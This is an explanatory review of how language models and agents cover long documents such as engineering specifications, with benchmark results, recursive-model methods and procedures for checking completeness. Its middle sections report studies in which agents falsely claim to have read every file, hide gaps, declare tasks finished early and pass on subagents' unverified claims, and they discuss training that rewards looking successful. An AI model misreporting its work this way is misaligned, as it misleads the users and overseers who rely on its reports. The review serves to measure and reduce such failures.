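Ye and colleagues also added ChatModel's components one by one and reported a significant improvement from the module records. They did not test the search for lost content separately, so its contribution is unknown and could be small, since Fox and colleagues found that models are poor at noticing omissions in medical notes. The pass rates don't measure this contribution reliably, because a design can pass its tests even if the record lacks a requirement that no test covers.

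### Having a program read every line

*Automated Extraction and Cross-Document Analysis of Aerospace Project Requirements Using LLMs* describes how Ben Slimene, Roa and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center stopped using a language model to read whole documents. Their prompts soon exceeded the context window, and the models made up more information as prompts grew to cover several documents. Retrieval still missed necessary context from other documents.

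The researchers now give the model only a sample of each document: parts of the table of contents, a few typical pages and some lines that contain requirement numbers or words such as "shall". The model uses this sample to write search patterns that describe how the document marks its requirements. An ordinary program applies the patterns to the full text and stores each requirement in a database.

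The program reads every line of text, costs very little to run and gives the same result every time, including the same omissions. It may miss every requirement in a format that the sample did not include, such as a table without the word "shall". Engineers therefore review the first results and correct the patterns.

The database also makes some gaps easy to find. In a space project, each requirement for a subsystem, such as the power supply, should cite a requirement for the whole spacecraft. The program flags subsystem requirements that cite nothing or cite a number that does not exist. It also flags spacecraft requirements that no subsystem requirement cites. These checks find missing links, but they do not find a requirement that is missing from both levels.

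Requirements for real space projects are often secret or subject to export controls, so the researchers tested the system on six documents for an invented mission. They report parse errors of 3 per cent, or about seven of the 225 requirements if the figure counts requirements. A parse error could be a garbled entry rather than a missing one, so the figure does not give recall or precision. Real documents by many authors are probably less uniform and harder to parse.

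Language models were less reliable at judging whether each requirement was ambiguous and whether engineers could test it. The best models had a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on requirements with the problem and its accuracy on those without it.

Suppose 120 of the 1,200 requirements in the example specification are ambiguous, and a model correctly classifies 75 per cent of both the ambiguous and the clear ones. Even if the program extracted every requirement perfectly, the model would miss 30 ambiguous requirements and wrongly flag 270 clear ones.

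## Do agents read every file they are asked to review, and do they say so when they do not?

The program in the German Aerospace Center's system goes through every line of a document, but an agent chooses which files to open. The engineer usually sees only the agent's final report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared such reports with transcripts, the complete records of what the agents did. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 reviews, the agent took in nothing from at least one file. Four fifths of the reports on those reviews claimed full coverage or did not mention the gap.

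### Five reviews that fit in the context window

The OverclaimBench test has five tasks. In each, an agent receives a folder of files and writes a one-page brief. The five folders contain 15 planted defects in total.

| Task | Files counted | Tokens | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 17,381 | 4 | The service stores full card numbers |
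| Review of a cloud infrastructure | 100 | 53,616 | 1 | The response to a fraud alarm is off |
| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 99,792 | 4 | A bulk operation checks permission for the first account only |
| Planning a software team's next sprint | 519 | 133,374 | 3 | A failing backup reports success |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 380,878 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |

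The example specification, at 240,000 tokens, would fall between the two largest folders in size. Every folder fitted within the context windows of the eight commercial models, which were all at least 500,000 tokens. The researchers could not rule out that context limits affected the other four models, which were open-weight.

The commercial models ran in their makers' tools, such as Claude Code and Codex, and the open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code.

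### What counts as reading a file

To measure coverage, software finds the lines that appear in only one file. It counts a file as touched if at least one of that file's unique lines appears in the output of a tool the agent used. Text that a subagent read also counts, but seeing only the file's name does not.

This measure is very lenient. If each of the example specification's 40 modules were a separate file, a search that returned one unique line from each would touch every file, though the agent might have seen only 40 lines. So the researchers also measured the share of unique lines that the agents read. Only 19.3 per cent of runs covered every unique line. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8 per cent covered less than half of the lines.

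An agent does not always need to open every file. Belcak and colleagues found that selective reading was enough for many questions, and an agent may reasonably judge that a table of colour codes is irrelevant to security. The engineer still needs to know which files the agent did not read.

### What the reports said about the gap

The prompts asked the agents to explain how they had scoped their reviews. For the 774 runs that missed at least one file, Claude Opus 4.8 compared each report with the list of touched and untouched files. It found that 52.8 per cent of the reports explicitly claimed full coverage, 27.5 per cent did not mention the gap, and 19.6 per cent disclosed it.

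| Model | Runs that missed a file | Of these, claimed full coverage | Did not mention the gap | Disclosed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
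| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks) | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open-weight) | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (open-weight) | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (open-weight) | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |

Some agents falsely claimed to have read every file. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 touched only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. In another, Claude Opus 5 never touched 46 of 221 files but said it had read them all, "not a sample". Opus 5 was more open in another case, where it read 74 proofs line by line and told the user that the unread ones were "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

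Reports that did not mention the untouched files are harder to judge. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had touched only 136 of them. Gemini touched 24 of 519 planning documents and described how it had filtered them by date and priority, which a careful reader might take as a sign that it had read only some of them.

The researchers had Opus 4.8 judge each of the 774 reports eight times. It gave the same verdict every time for 91.1 per cent of them, which shows that it was consistent but not necessarily right. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report made a false claim or merely failed to mention the gap.

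### Defects in the unread files

The agents reported a planted defect 83.2 per cent of the time when they had read every line needed to recognise it, and 1.8 per cent of the time when they had not. Overall, they missed about half the defects. These figures imply that around 80 per cent of the misses involved evidence that the agent had not fully read.

| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
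| Touched every file | 32.4% |
| Missed a file and claimed full coverage | 58.2% |
| Missed a file and did not mention it | 42.0% |
| Missed a file and disclosed it | 76.8% |

Runs that falsely claimed full coverage missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of runs that touched every file. The false claims did not cause the misses, since runs that disclosed a gap missed even more, though many of the latter were proof reviews, where defects were harder to spot. Disclosure still matters because a user who believes every file was read has no reason to check the skipped ones. In one infrastructure review, Claude Fable 5 claimed to have fully read about 100 files but had left 22 untouched, including the one that contained the disabled fraud alarm.

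Agents also missed some defects in text they had read. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof, it sometimes restated the wrong step correctly and then approved the proof. The model may have recognised the argument and reconstructed it from memory instead of checking the text. An agent reviewing a specification could similarly read an unusual time limit as the usual one.

### Requiring agents to delegate

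In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues required subagents in some runs and forbade them in others. Six Claude and GPT models did each of the five tasks 20 times under each instruction, for 1,200 runs in total.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched (average) | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Unique lines read (average) | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
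| Runs that missed a file | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Of these, claimed full coverage | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Of these, did not mention the gap | 20.2% | 43.6% |
| Of these, disclosed the gap | 19.3% | 6.2% |

Delegating to subagents improved coverage, and all six models found more defects. It also reduced the number of misleading reports from 276 to 183, because fewer reviews were incomplete. However, agents were less likely to disclose the gaps that remained. They did so in only 12 of 195 incomplete reviews, compared with 66 of 342 without subagents.

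A plausible reason is that the main agent receives its subagents' reports but not a full record of what they opened. If a subagent claims to have checked a folder, the main agent may repeat the claim without verifying it. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 sometimes does this. The two sets of incomplete reviews are not strictly comparable, though, because delegation had removed many of the easier cases. GPT-5.6 Terra, which seldom disclosed gaps under either instruction, produced a third of the incomplete reviews that remained.

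### Newer agents and larger collections

OverclaimBench did not include the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in the autumn. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) tested three of them on a related task. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol (both in Codex) and Claude Opus 5.5 (in Claude Code) had to find every document in a collection that met a condition, such as all contract clauses about revenue sharing. The researchers ran each agent 100 times, on random halves of ten collections.

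GPT-6.1 Sol found 62.8 per cent of the right documents, GPT-6 Astra 69.6 per cent and Opus 5.5 81.9 per cent. All three were much better at judging documents than at finding them. In small samples of 100 documents, they identified at least 93 per cent of the right ones.

The researchers measured coverage by looking for each document's unique five-word sequences in the output of the agents' tools. GPT-6.1 Sol saw no part of 98.9 per cent of the texts in a collection of 291,000 short texts. It read a small sample, wrote search rules and applied them with a program, which found 2,057 of the roughly 11,600 correct answers. Across the collections, the agents returned 91 per cent of the correct documents that had at least half of their unique sequences appear in the tool output.

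In 184 of their 200 runs, the two GPT agents did not acknowledge in their final message that the search was incomplete. In 72 of its 100 runs, Opus 5.5 said that its results might be incomplete, and in 27 others it gave a more limited caveat. The GPT agents' omission is weaker evidence of misleading behaviour than in OverclaimBench, because the prompts asked for a list of documents, not an account of the search.

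Two of the collections are closer to a specification in size. The agents searched half of each, about 280,000 and 340,000 tokens. The GPT agents processed about as many new tokens as those halves contained, and all three agents found 91 to 97 per cent of the right documents. This suggests that newer agents may read most of a specification-sized collection when a task clearly requires checking every item. A request for a one-page brief, as in OverclaimBench, gives an agent less reason to do so.

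### Search agents that stop too early

An agent can also read everything it opens and still finish before checking what the user asked. *When Is Enough Not Enough?* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 215 questions whose answers had to meet at least three separate conditions. An engineer might similarly ask for a relay that switches within 10 milliseconds, works at 85 °C and has a safety certificate.

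After each step of an agent's search, a second model updated a table of possible answers and conditions. For each condition, it recorded whether the search results supported or contradicted it, and whether the agent was treating it as met. The researchers called a final answer underverified if the search results did not support every condition. In the relay example, this could happen in four ways:

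- the agent asserts that the relay has a certificate without having seen any evidence
- it overlooks a datasheet that gives a maximum of 70 °C
- it repeats similar searches, learns nothing new and gives up
- it answers without ever considering the certificate.

The strongest agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, gave underverified answers to 52.1 per cent of the questions, and the weakest to 94.9 per cent. For Tongyi, answers that were underverified but still correct made up 19.1 per cent of the total. The agent may have known the missing facts from training, but a user could not have confirmed them from its search.

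Tongyi stopped without considering a condition in 33 per cent of its runs, and a simple agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, did so in 60 per cent. When the researchers showed the simple agent the current state of the table after each step, its share of underverified answers fell from 76.3 to 49.8 per cent and its accuracy rose from 39.1 to 50.7 per cent.

Forcing the same agent to keep searching reduced underverified answers almost as much, to 52.9 per cent, but raised accuracy to only 41.3 per cent and added about 27 steps. Tracking unresolved conditions therefore seems to have helped more than extra searching alone. The table made little difference to Tongyi, whose share of underverified answers fell by less than one percentage point.

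Newer agents also stop early. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents on long tasks carried out on behalf of patients. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 71 per cent ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work remained. Only 219 runs reached the action limit. Of 717 final summaries that clearly claimed completion, 32 per cent came from runs that had not achieved everything required.

In a shopping test described in *CAVEAT* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had to find the best product in a catalogue designed to steer it towards worse ones. In all 50 of its failed runs on the hardest version, it stopped on the first of 88 pages and bought a product that met the basic requirements.

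### Why might an agent claim more than it did?

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward models for appearing to finish a task. They offer two versions of this explanation but did not test either.

Two features of training could lead a model to claim it read files that it skipped. First, the people or programs that grade its work may rely heavily on its final report. A confident claim of full coverage may then earn a better grade than an honest account of a gap, so the model learns to make such claims. Second, the training tasks may be easy enough that the model always does the work it reports, so training never distinguishes between doing the work and claiming to have done it. The difference appears only when a later task is long enough that making the claim takes much less effort than doing the work.

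OpenAI's experience gives some support to the first version. The company attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. It later trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but 93.6 per cent of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were still misleading.

The idea that models try to appear successful comes from Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay by Ryan Greenblatt. He writes that AI systems often stop early and claim to have finished, mostly on larger or harder tasks. The essay draws on his own experience, so it proposes the hypothesis more than it tests it.

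Sometimes the agent cannot tell that its search was incomplete. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a search tool for a historical archive that returned at most 20 documents and introduced them with "Found 20 document(s)". The archive had 4,772 matches for the year 1920. Another tool reported that it had searched a document's full text, although it had stopped after a million characters.

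Jeffries gave three models the same search results with either the misleading wording or a clear statement of the limits. With the misleading wording, 62 per cent of answers about the number of matches claimed more than the evidence supported, compared with none with the clear wording. For searches that had covered only part of a document, the rate fell from 100 to 8 per cent. The clear versions sometimes also included instructions on how to treat the limits, so stating the limits may not account for the whole improvement.

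A second model that checks the answer can be misled in the same way. Jeffries showed three models false answers about search coverage, the number of matches and estimated page numbers. The models accepted every false answer when the tool's output had the misleading wording and rejected every one when it had the clear wording. If a tool shows only the first 20 requirements that contain "shall", both the agent and its checker may conclude that the specification has only 20 such requirements.

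### How common are false claims in everyday use?

OverclaimBench's rates probably do not apply to agents in general. The benchmark has only five tasks, none of which is a review of an engineering specification. The researchers deliberately made the tasks demanding, because simpler folders did not reliably produce false claims. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Anthropic's models.

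Studies of real programming sessions give very different rates of inaccurate reporting by agents, partly because they count different things. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports with the records of the agents' work and found that 37.2 per cent contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. Of another 339 claims, which agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them, 69.3 per cent overstated what the agent had achieved, for example by announcing a repair that did not work.

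*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe misrepresentation of success in only about 2 per cent of 8,600 sessions. Its examples include agents that falsely claimed to have another agent's approval. Many of the unsupported claims Yang and colleagues counted were probably less serious, and the studies' rates are compatible if most were minor.

How often agents falsely claim success also depends on the setting. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. When agents failed at airline and retail tasks, they falsely claimed success 45 to 48 per cent of the time. In telecom support, where the simulated customer could also take actions, the rate was 3 per cent.

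## Which procedures raise coverage, and how can it be checked?

An agent that chooses which files to open can skip some of them without telling anyone. One remedy is to have an ordinary program keep the list of modules instead, send each one to the model and check that an answer comes back. The model may still misjudge what it reads, but the program will detect any module that was skipped.

### A module-by-module procedure

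For the example specification, the procedure could have six steps:

1. A program lists the 40 modules from the table of contents and checks them against the headings in the file, because a contents page can be out of date. It also records all 1,200 requirement numbers.
2. It sends each module to the model in a fresh context, together with Module 2, which defines the shared terms.
3. For every requirement, the model returns the number and either a finding with an exact quotation or the words "nothing found". The program rejects any quotation that does not occur in the text.
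4. The program looks up each cross-reference and sends the cited text to the model with the requirement that cites it. The pump requirement, for example, goes back with the table from Module 9.
5. The program merges the answers by requirement number. No model rewrites them, so this step cannot lose any.
6. It compares the result with the list from step 1 and repeats the call for anything without an answer.

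Step 2 uses about 474,000 input tokens, which cost just under $5 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with $96 for sending the whole specification 40 times. Each response has to cover only 30 requirements, so the limit on output length matters much less.

Separate studies support these steps, and combining them may work better or worse than using each step alone. Dou and colleagues' checklist, which a model filled in chunk by chunk, recovered far more details of legal cases than summaries did. Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues report in *MultiVulnBench* that models were almost perfect at finding a single security flaw in a file, but that recall fell sharply as the number of flaws grew. A module with many faults may therefore need to be split further.

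A model can repeatedly write "nothing found" without looking hard, so the instructions should specify what to look for. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a model reviewed short programs with their specifications and some of their tests. When one added sentence told it to find what those tests did not cover, it flagged 25 of 56 defective programs instead of 10. It may also have flagged more correct programs, although that increase could be due to chance.

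### Finding out what cites a table

Step 4, like DeepSpecs, follows references only from the citing text to what it cites. The program can reverse its list of references to find every requirement that cites a given table, but any reference it failed to recognise will be missing from both lists.

*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) examines the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026. Volunteers were shortening the proof by deleting declarations (named definitions and results) that nothing seemed to use. The working rule was to delete whatever no other file used, but 96.5 per cent of the 454,574 declarations that met this condition were in use within their own file. In one case, a text search missed a use because the name came after a dot,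 and the deletion broke the build.

Their earlier work gives a formula for such errors. If a program recognises each reference with probability q, independently of the others, an item with k references appears to have none with probability

(1 − q)ᵏ

At q = 0.9, this is 10 per cent for a table cited in one requirement and 0.1 per cent for a table cited in three. An engineer is therefore most likely to get a false all-clear for a table with only one citation.

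### Recursive language models

Instead of following a fixed procedure, a model can decide for itself how to divide a document. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, proposed a way of doing this in December 2025. Their system stores the document as data in a Python session and keeps it out of the model's context. The main model receives the question, the document's length, a short extract and instructions for reaching the rest. It then works as follows:

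1. It writes code that looks at parts of the document and splits it into pieces.
2. The code sends pieces to further model calls, each with its own question, and stores the answers.
3. The main model sees a shortened printout of the results and writes more code if necessary.
4. The code assembles the final answer, which can be longer than any single response.

An agent can also divide up the work among ordinary subagents, but it usually has to write out each assignment. Here, a few lines of code can start a call for every module or every pair of modules.

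With one level of recursion, the main model can call other models. With two levels, those models also get their own Python sessions and can make further calls. In the table, GPT-5 is the main model and the smaller GPT-5 mini answers the calls. The first task comes from Oolong, where the answer depends on nearly every line of the text. The second, Oolong-Pairs, requires finding all pairs of entries that meet a condition.

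| Method | Oolong, 131,000 tokens | Average cost | Oolong-Pairs, 32,000 tokens | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reading directly | 44.0 | $0.14 | 0.1 | $0.16 |
| Repeated summarising | 46.0 | $0.13 | 0.1 | $0.13 |
| Python session, no further calls | 36.0 | $0.37 | 43.9 | $0.69 |
| One level of recursion | 56.0 | $0.43 | 58.0 | $0.33 |
| Two levels | 56.5 | $1.10 | 65.5 | $0.33 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | $0.51 | 76.0 | $0.39 |

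On Oolong, the Python session alone lowered the score. In several runs without further calls, models sorted the entries by keywords instead of reading them. One level of recursion beat direct reading by 12 points, which is only about six of the 50 questions.

The improvement on Oolong-Pairs is far too large to be chance, even with only 20 questions. Much of it appeared before the model could make any further calls, so code that builds a long list of pairs probably produced a large part of the benefit.

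Costs varied widely between runs. With one level of recursion on Oolong, the standard deviation was $0.85, twice the average cost. Zhang and colleagues report that the typical recursive run was cheaper than direct reading, but that a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer raised the average.

How well recursion works also depends on the model's programming ability. The open-weight Qwen3-Coder improved from 36 to 48 on Oolong with one level of recursion but fell to 26 with two. It often made syntax errors, and it made more of them with the extra calls. It also needed a warning against making too many calls, because it would otherwise make thousands for basic tasks.

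A recursive model may read only part of a document, using its general knowledge to choose which parts to search, as an agent does. One code example in the researchers' prompt splits a document at its headings, summarises each section and answers from the summaries. Applied to a specification, that code would process every module but could still lose most of the requirements.

### A reproduction with mixed results

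In March 2026, Wang tried the method on two open-weight models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, with up to two levels of recursion.

| Method | DeepSeek, Oolong | Kimi, Oolong | DeepSeek, needle test | Kimi, needle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading directly | 0.0% | 86.6% | 100% | 100% |
| One level of recursion | 42.1% | 60.0% | 85% | 90% |
| Two levels | 33.7% | 55.0% | 70% | 90% |

Some or all of DeepSeek's rise from 0 to 42.1 per cent may come from better formatting. According to the paper's appendix, when DeepSeek read directly and scored 0, it had found the answers but gave long explanations instead of the short format that the scoring required.

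Formatting also explains some of the failures with recursion. In one run, Kimi worked out a count and then returned the line of code that would print it.

Kimi did worse with recursion, perhaps because the texts were probably short and it had little to gain. Each score is based on 20 questions, so the drop from one level of recursion to two is one question for Kimi and fewer than two for DeepSeek. This is weak evidence against a second level, although Qwen3-Coder's results also count against it.

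The delays from recursion are harder to dismiss. On the needle test, DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds per question when reading directly, 89.3 seconds with one level of recursion and 344.5 seconds with two. Wang ran the calls one after another, but running them in parallel would shorten the wait.

The procedure above requires quotations because a model can answer from its training data instead of the text. DeepSeek with two levels of recursion did this when asked for the "magic numbers" in a text. It listed 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the magic numbers of nuclear physics. A program that searched the text for the supporting quotation would have rejected the answer.

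### Handing modules to full agents

*Recursive Agent Harnesses* replaces the plain model calls with agents that can open files, search and run code. A main agent writes a script that starts many of these agents at once, each with its own context. With GPT-5 throughout, this system scored 81.4 per cent on 199 Oolong questions. The comparison scores, 71.8 per cent for a single programming agent and 64.4 per cent for a recursive language model, come from an earlier paper.

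The gain was less certain at the length of a large specification. On texts of about 262,000 tokens, the system scored 57.1 per cent with GPT-5 and 92.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but each length had at most 16 questions. The researchers did not measure the cost.

The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether the main agent always delegated. According to one passage, the agent wrote a script for every question, but according to another it sometimes answered directly, mostly when the text was long. If the second account is right, even a system built for delegation needs a program that checks whether the agent delegated.

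Training can make a model better at delegating. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, gave each agent a reward for solving its own task and a bonus for the success of the subagents it started:

reward = own success + λ × average success of its subagents

With λ = 0.4, an agent that solves its task and has three of four subagents succeed receives a reward of 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. Using the average matters because when the researchers rewarded the number of successful subagents instead, the model started many subagents on easy, unnecessary tasks, and its success rate eventually fell.

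A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, trained on Oolong-Real, the part of the benchmark that uses game transcripts, scored 0.320 on average, compared with 0.203 for a version trained to work alone. The first model took 14 times as long on questions that both could answer. The transcripts did not fit in the 32,000-token window used in training, so the version that worked alone had learned to search for patterns instead of reading. Part of the gain therefore comes from reading the text.

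Nearly all successful runs on these transcripts used a single layer of subagents. In a crafting game where making one object requires making others first, the same training led to deeper delegation. A specification with 40 modules resembles the transcripts more than the game, so one call per module is probably enough unless a module is very long.

### Conflicts between modules

Two modules can each look correct alone and still contradict each other. Module 31 might give the pump 200 milliseconds to stop, while Module 17 requires it to keep running for a full second after any fault. If neither module cites the other, following references from one will not lead to the other.

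Forty modules form 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs. Sending each pair to the model separately would take 9.4 million tokens, or about $94 of GPT-6 Astra input. Grouping the modules would reduce this to about $22. The program would form ten groups of four and send every combination of two groups, so that each pair of modules appears together in at least one of 45 calls. However, each call would contain 240 requirements, so the model could more easily overlook a conflict.

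Some conflicts appear only when three modules are read together, and there are 9,880 sets of three. A table of extracted facts can reveal many of these conflicts with less work than checking every set. For each requirement, the model records the component, quantity, value and operating mode. Code then sorts the rows so that everything about stopping the pump is in one place. GPT-5.6 Sol used a table and a script this way when it found every contradictory memo in LongHarness Bench. The method fails if two modules use different names for the same pump, or if a conflict involves behaviour that doesn't fit in the columns.

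Reading the whole specification at once is still useful here. *SEER* (2026), which compares its own method with a recursive language model, warns that independent calls can break up chains of reasoning that run through a document. The warning concerns documents that fit in a single context window, as the example does. For another $2.40, an engineer can add one full-text pass to check only for conflicts between modules.

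### Why high recall per module is not enough

Suppose a model has a 95 per cent chance of handling any one module fully, and that its failures are independent. The chance that it handles all 40 fully is

0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13

If a model handles each module fully 99 per cent of the time, the chance of a complete review is 0.67. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would require a rate of 99.87 per cent per module.

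The review with a 95 per cent chance of completing each module would still look good by most measures, since it would complete 38 of the 40 modules on average. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the other two contain.

Real failures are probably not independent. If the software drops every table, it spoils all the modules with tables and none of the others. This clustering makes a flawless review more likely than calculated, but it makes the bad reviews worse.

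A second pass could raise the chance that every module is fully handled at least once from 13 to 90 per cent, if it had its own independent 95 per cent chance with each module. If it repaired only half of the modules that the first pass had failed on, that chance would be 36 per cent.

The available evidence is closer to the pessimistic case. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, one reading by a model caught 10.7 per cent of the defective programs, and eight readings together caught 30.0 per cent. If each reading had independently had a 10.7 per cent chance of catching each defective program, eight would have caught about 60 per cent. The eight readings also flagged 16 per cent of the correct programs. Twenty readings by models from three families caught 48.2 per cent of the defective programs and flagged 36 per cent of the correct ones.

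### Estimating how many items remain unseen

Comparing two passes can also give a rough estimate of how much both have missed. The method, capture–recapture, comes from biology. Researchers catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many of the next catch have marks. If most do, the population is probably not much larger than the number already caught. Software engineers have applied the same reasoning to faults in documents and code since 1992.

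Suppose one pass over the specification finds 80 genuine faults, a second finds 75, and 66 are in both lists. The second pass found 66 of the first pass's 80 faults, or 82.5 per cent. If it found the same share of all the faults, its 75 are 82.5 per cent of the total. In general,

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found by each pass and m is the number found by both. Here the estimate is 80 × 75 / 66 ≈ 91. The two lists together contain 80 + 75 − 66 = 89 different faults, so about two remain unseen.

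El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, compared several versions of the formula in simulated inspections. They recommend one by Chapman, which is more reliable for small numbers and still works if the lists have nothing in common:

estimated total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

For the 89 faults it gives almost the same answer, 90.9.

Both formulas assume that every fault is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that a specification has 90 easy faults and 30 hard ones, and that each pass has a 90 per cent chance of finding each easy fault and a 10 per cent chance of finding each hard one. On average, each pass finds 84 faults, and about 73 are in both lists. The estimated total is 97, and the lists contain 95 different faults. The estimated number remaining is again about two, but the true number is 25.

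Two passes by the same model are likely to have this problem, because whatever made a fault hard to see the first time is still there the second time. Snyk, a company that sells a code scanner, had models review the same code five times with the same instructions (Snyk, 2026). In the full results, *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 found all the flaws of ten types on Snyk's reference list, including SQL injection, and none of the flaws of four other types, such as insecure transport, in all five reviews. Any two of those reviews would have matched on the listed flaws of these 14 types, and a capture–recapture estimate would have put the number of missed flaws at zero. Snyk's own scanner produced the reference list, so some of the missed entries may not be serious flaws.

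A model from another company is a better choice for the second pass, but it may miss similar things. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 it gives as typical for people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do this more often. Neither study tested document reviews.

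Some errors raise the estimate instead. Of the models' 161 findings that were not on Snyk's list, 80 appeared in only one of the five reviews. If many of these were false alarms, they would lengthen the lists without adding to the overlap. Takamatsu and colleagues compare such entries to the "ghost" animals that biologists create when they misidentify a sample. The estimate also rises if two passes describe one fault in different words and the program counts it twice. In the example with 89 faults, failing to match six of the 66 shared ones would raise the estimated total from 91 to 100. Matching faults by requirement number reduces this risk, and a person should remove false alarms before anyone applies the formula.

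Researchers who tested capture–recapture on human inspectors disagree about whether two inspectors are enough. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* concluded that no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors and that the estimates were substantially too low. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found underestimates and corrected them with a factor based on experience.

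El Emam and Laitenberger are more optimistic because they asked only whether the estimate leads to the right decision about reinspecting a document. Suppose inspectors find 20 of 30 faults, and the organisation requires them to find at least 57 per cent. An estimate of 24 faults is 20 per cent too low, but still correctly leads them to accept the inspection. An engineer using language models therefore has good reason to make another pass when the estimate of unseen faults is high, but a low estimate is poor evidence that the review is complete.

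### Checking a sample by hand

Transcripts can show which text reached a model, and defects planted in the specification can show whether the model detects faults of a known kind. A person who reads part of the specification without seeing the model's output can also find what every model misses.

To check a list of requirements, an engineer could pick 100 of the 1,200 at random from the source and look for each one in the list. If all 100 are there, the list is probably good but may be incomplete. Even if 34 requirements were missing, the sample would contain none of them about 5 per cent of the time. To rule out more than a handful of omissions, the engineer would have to check most of the specification, which a program can do in seconds if every requirement has a number. The engineer's time is better spent reading a few whole modules for faults that can't be found by matching numbers.
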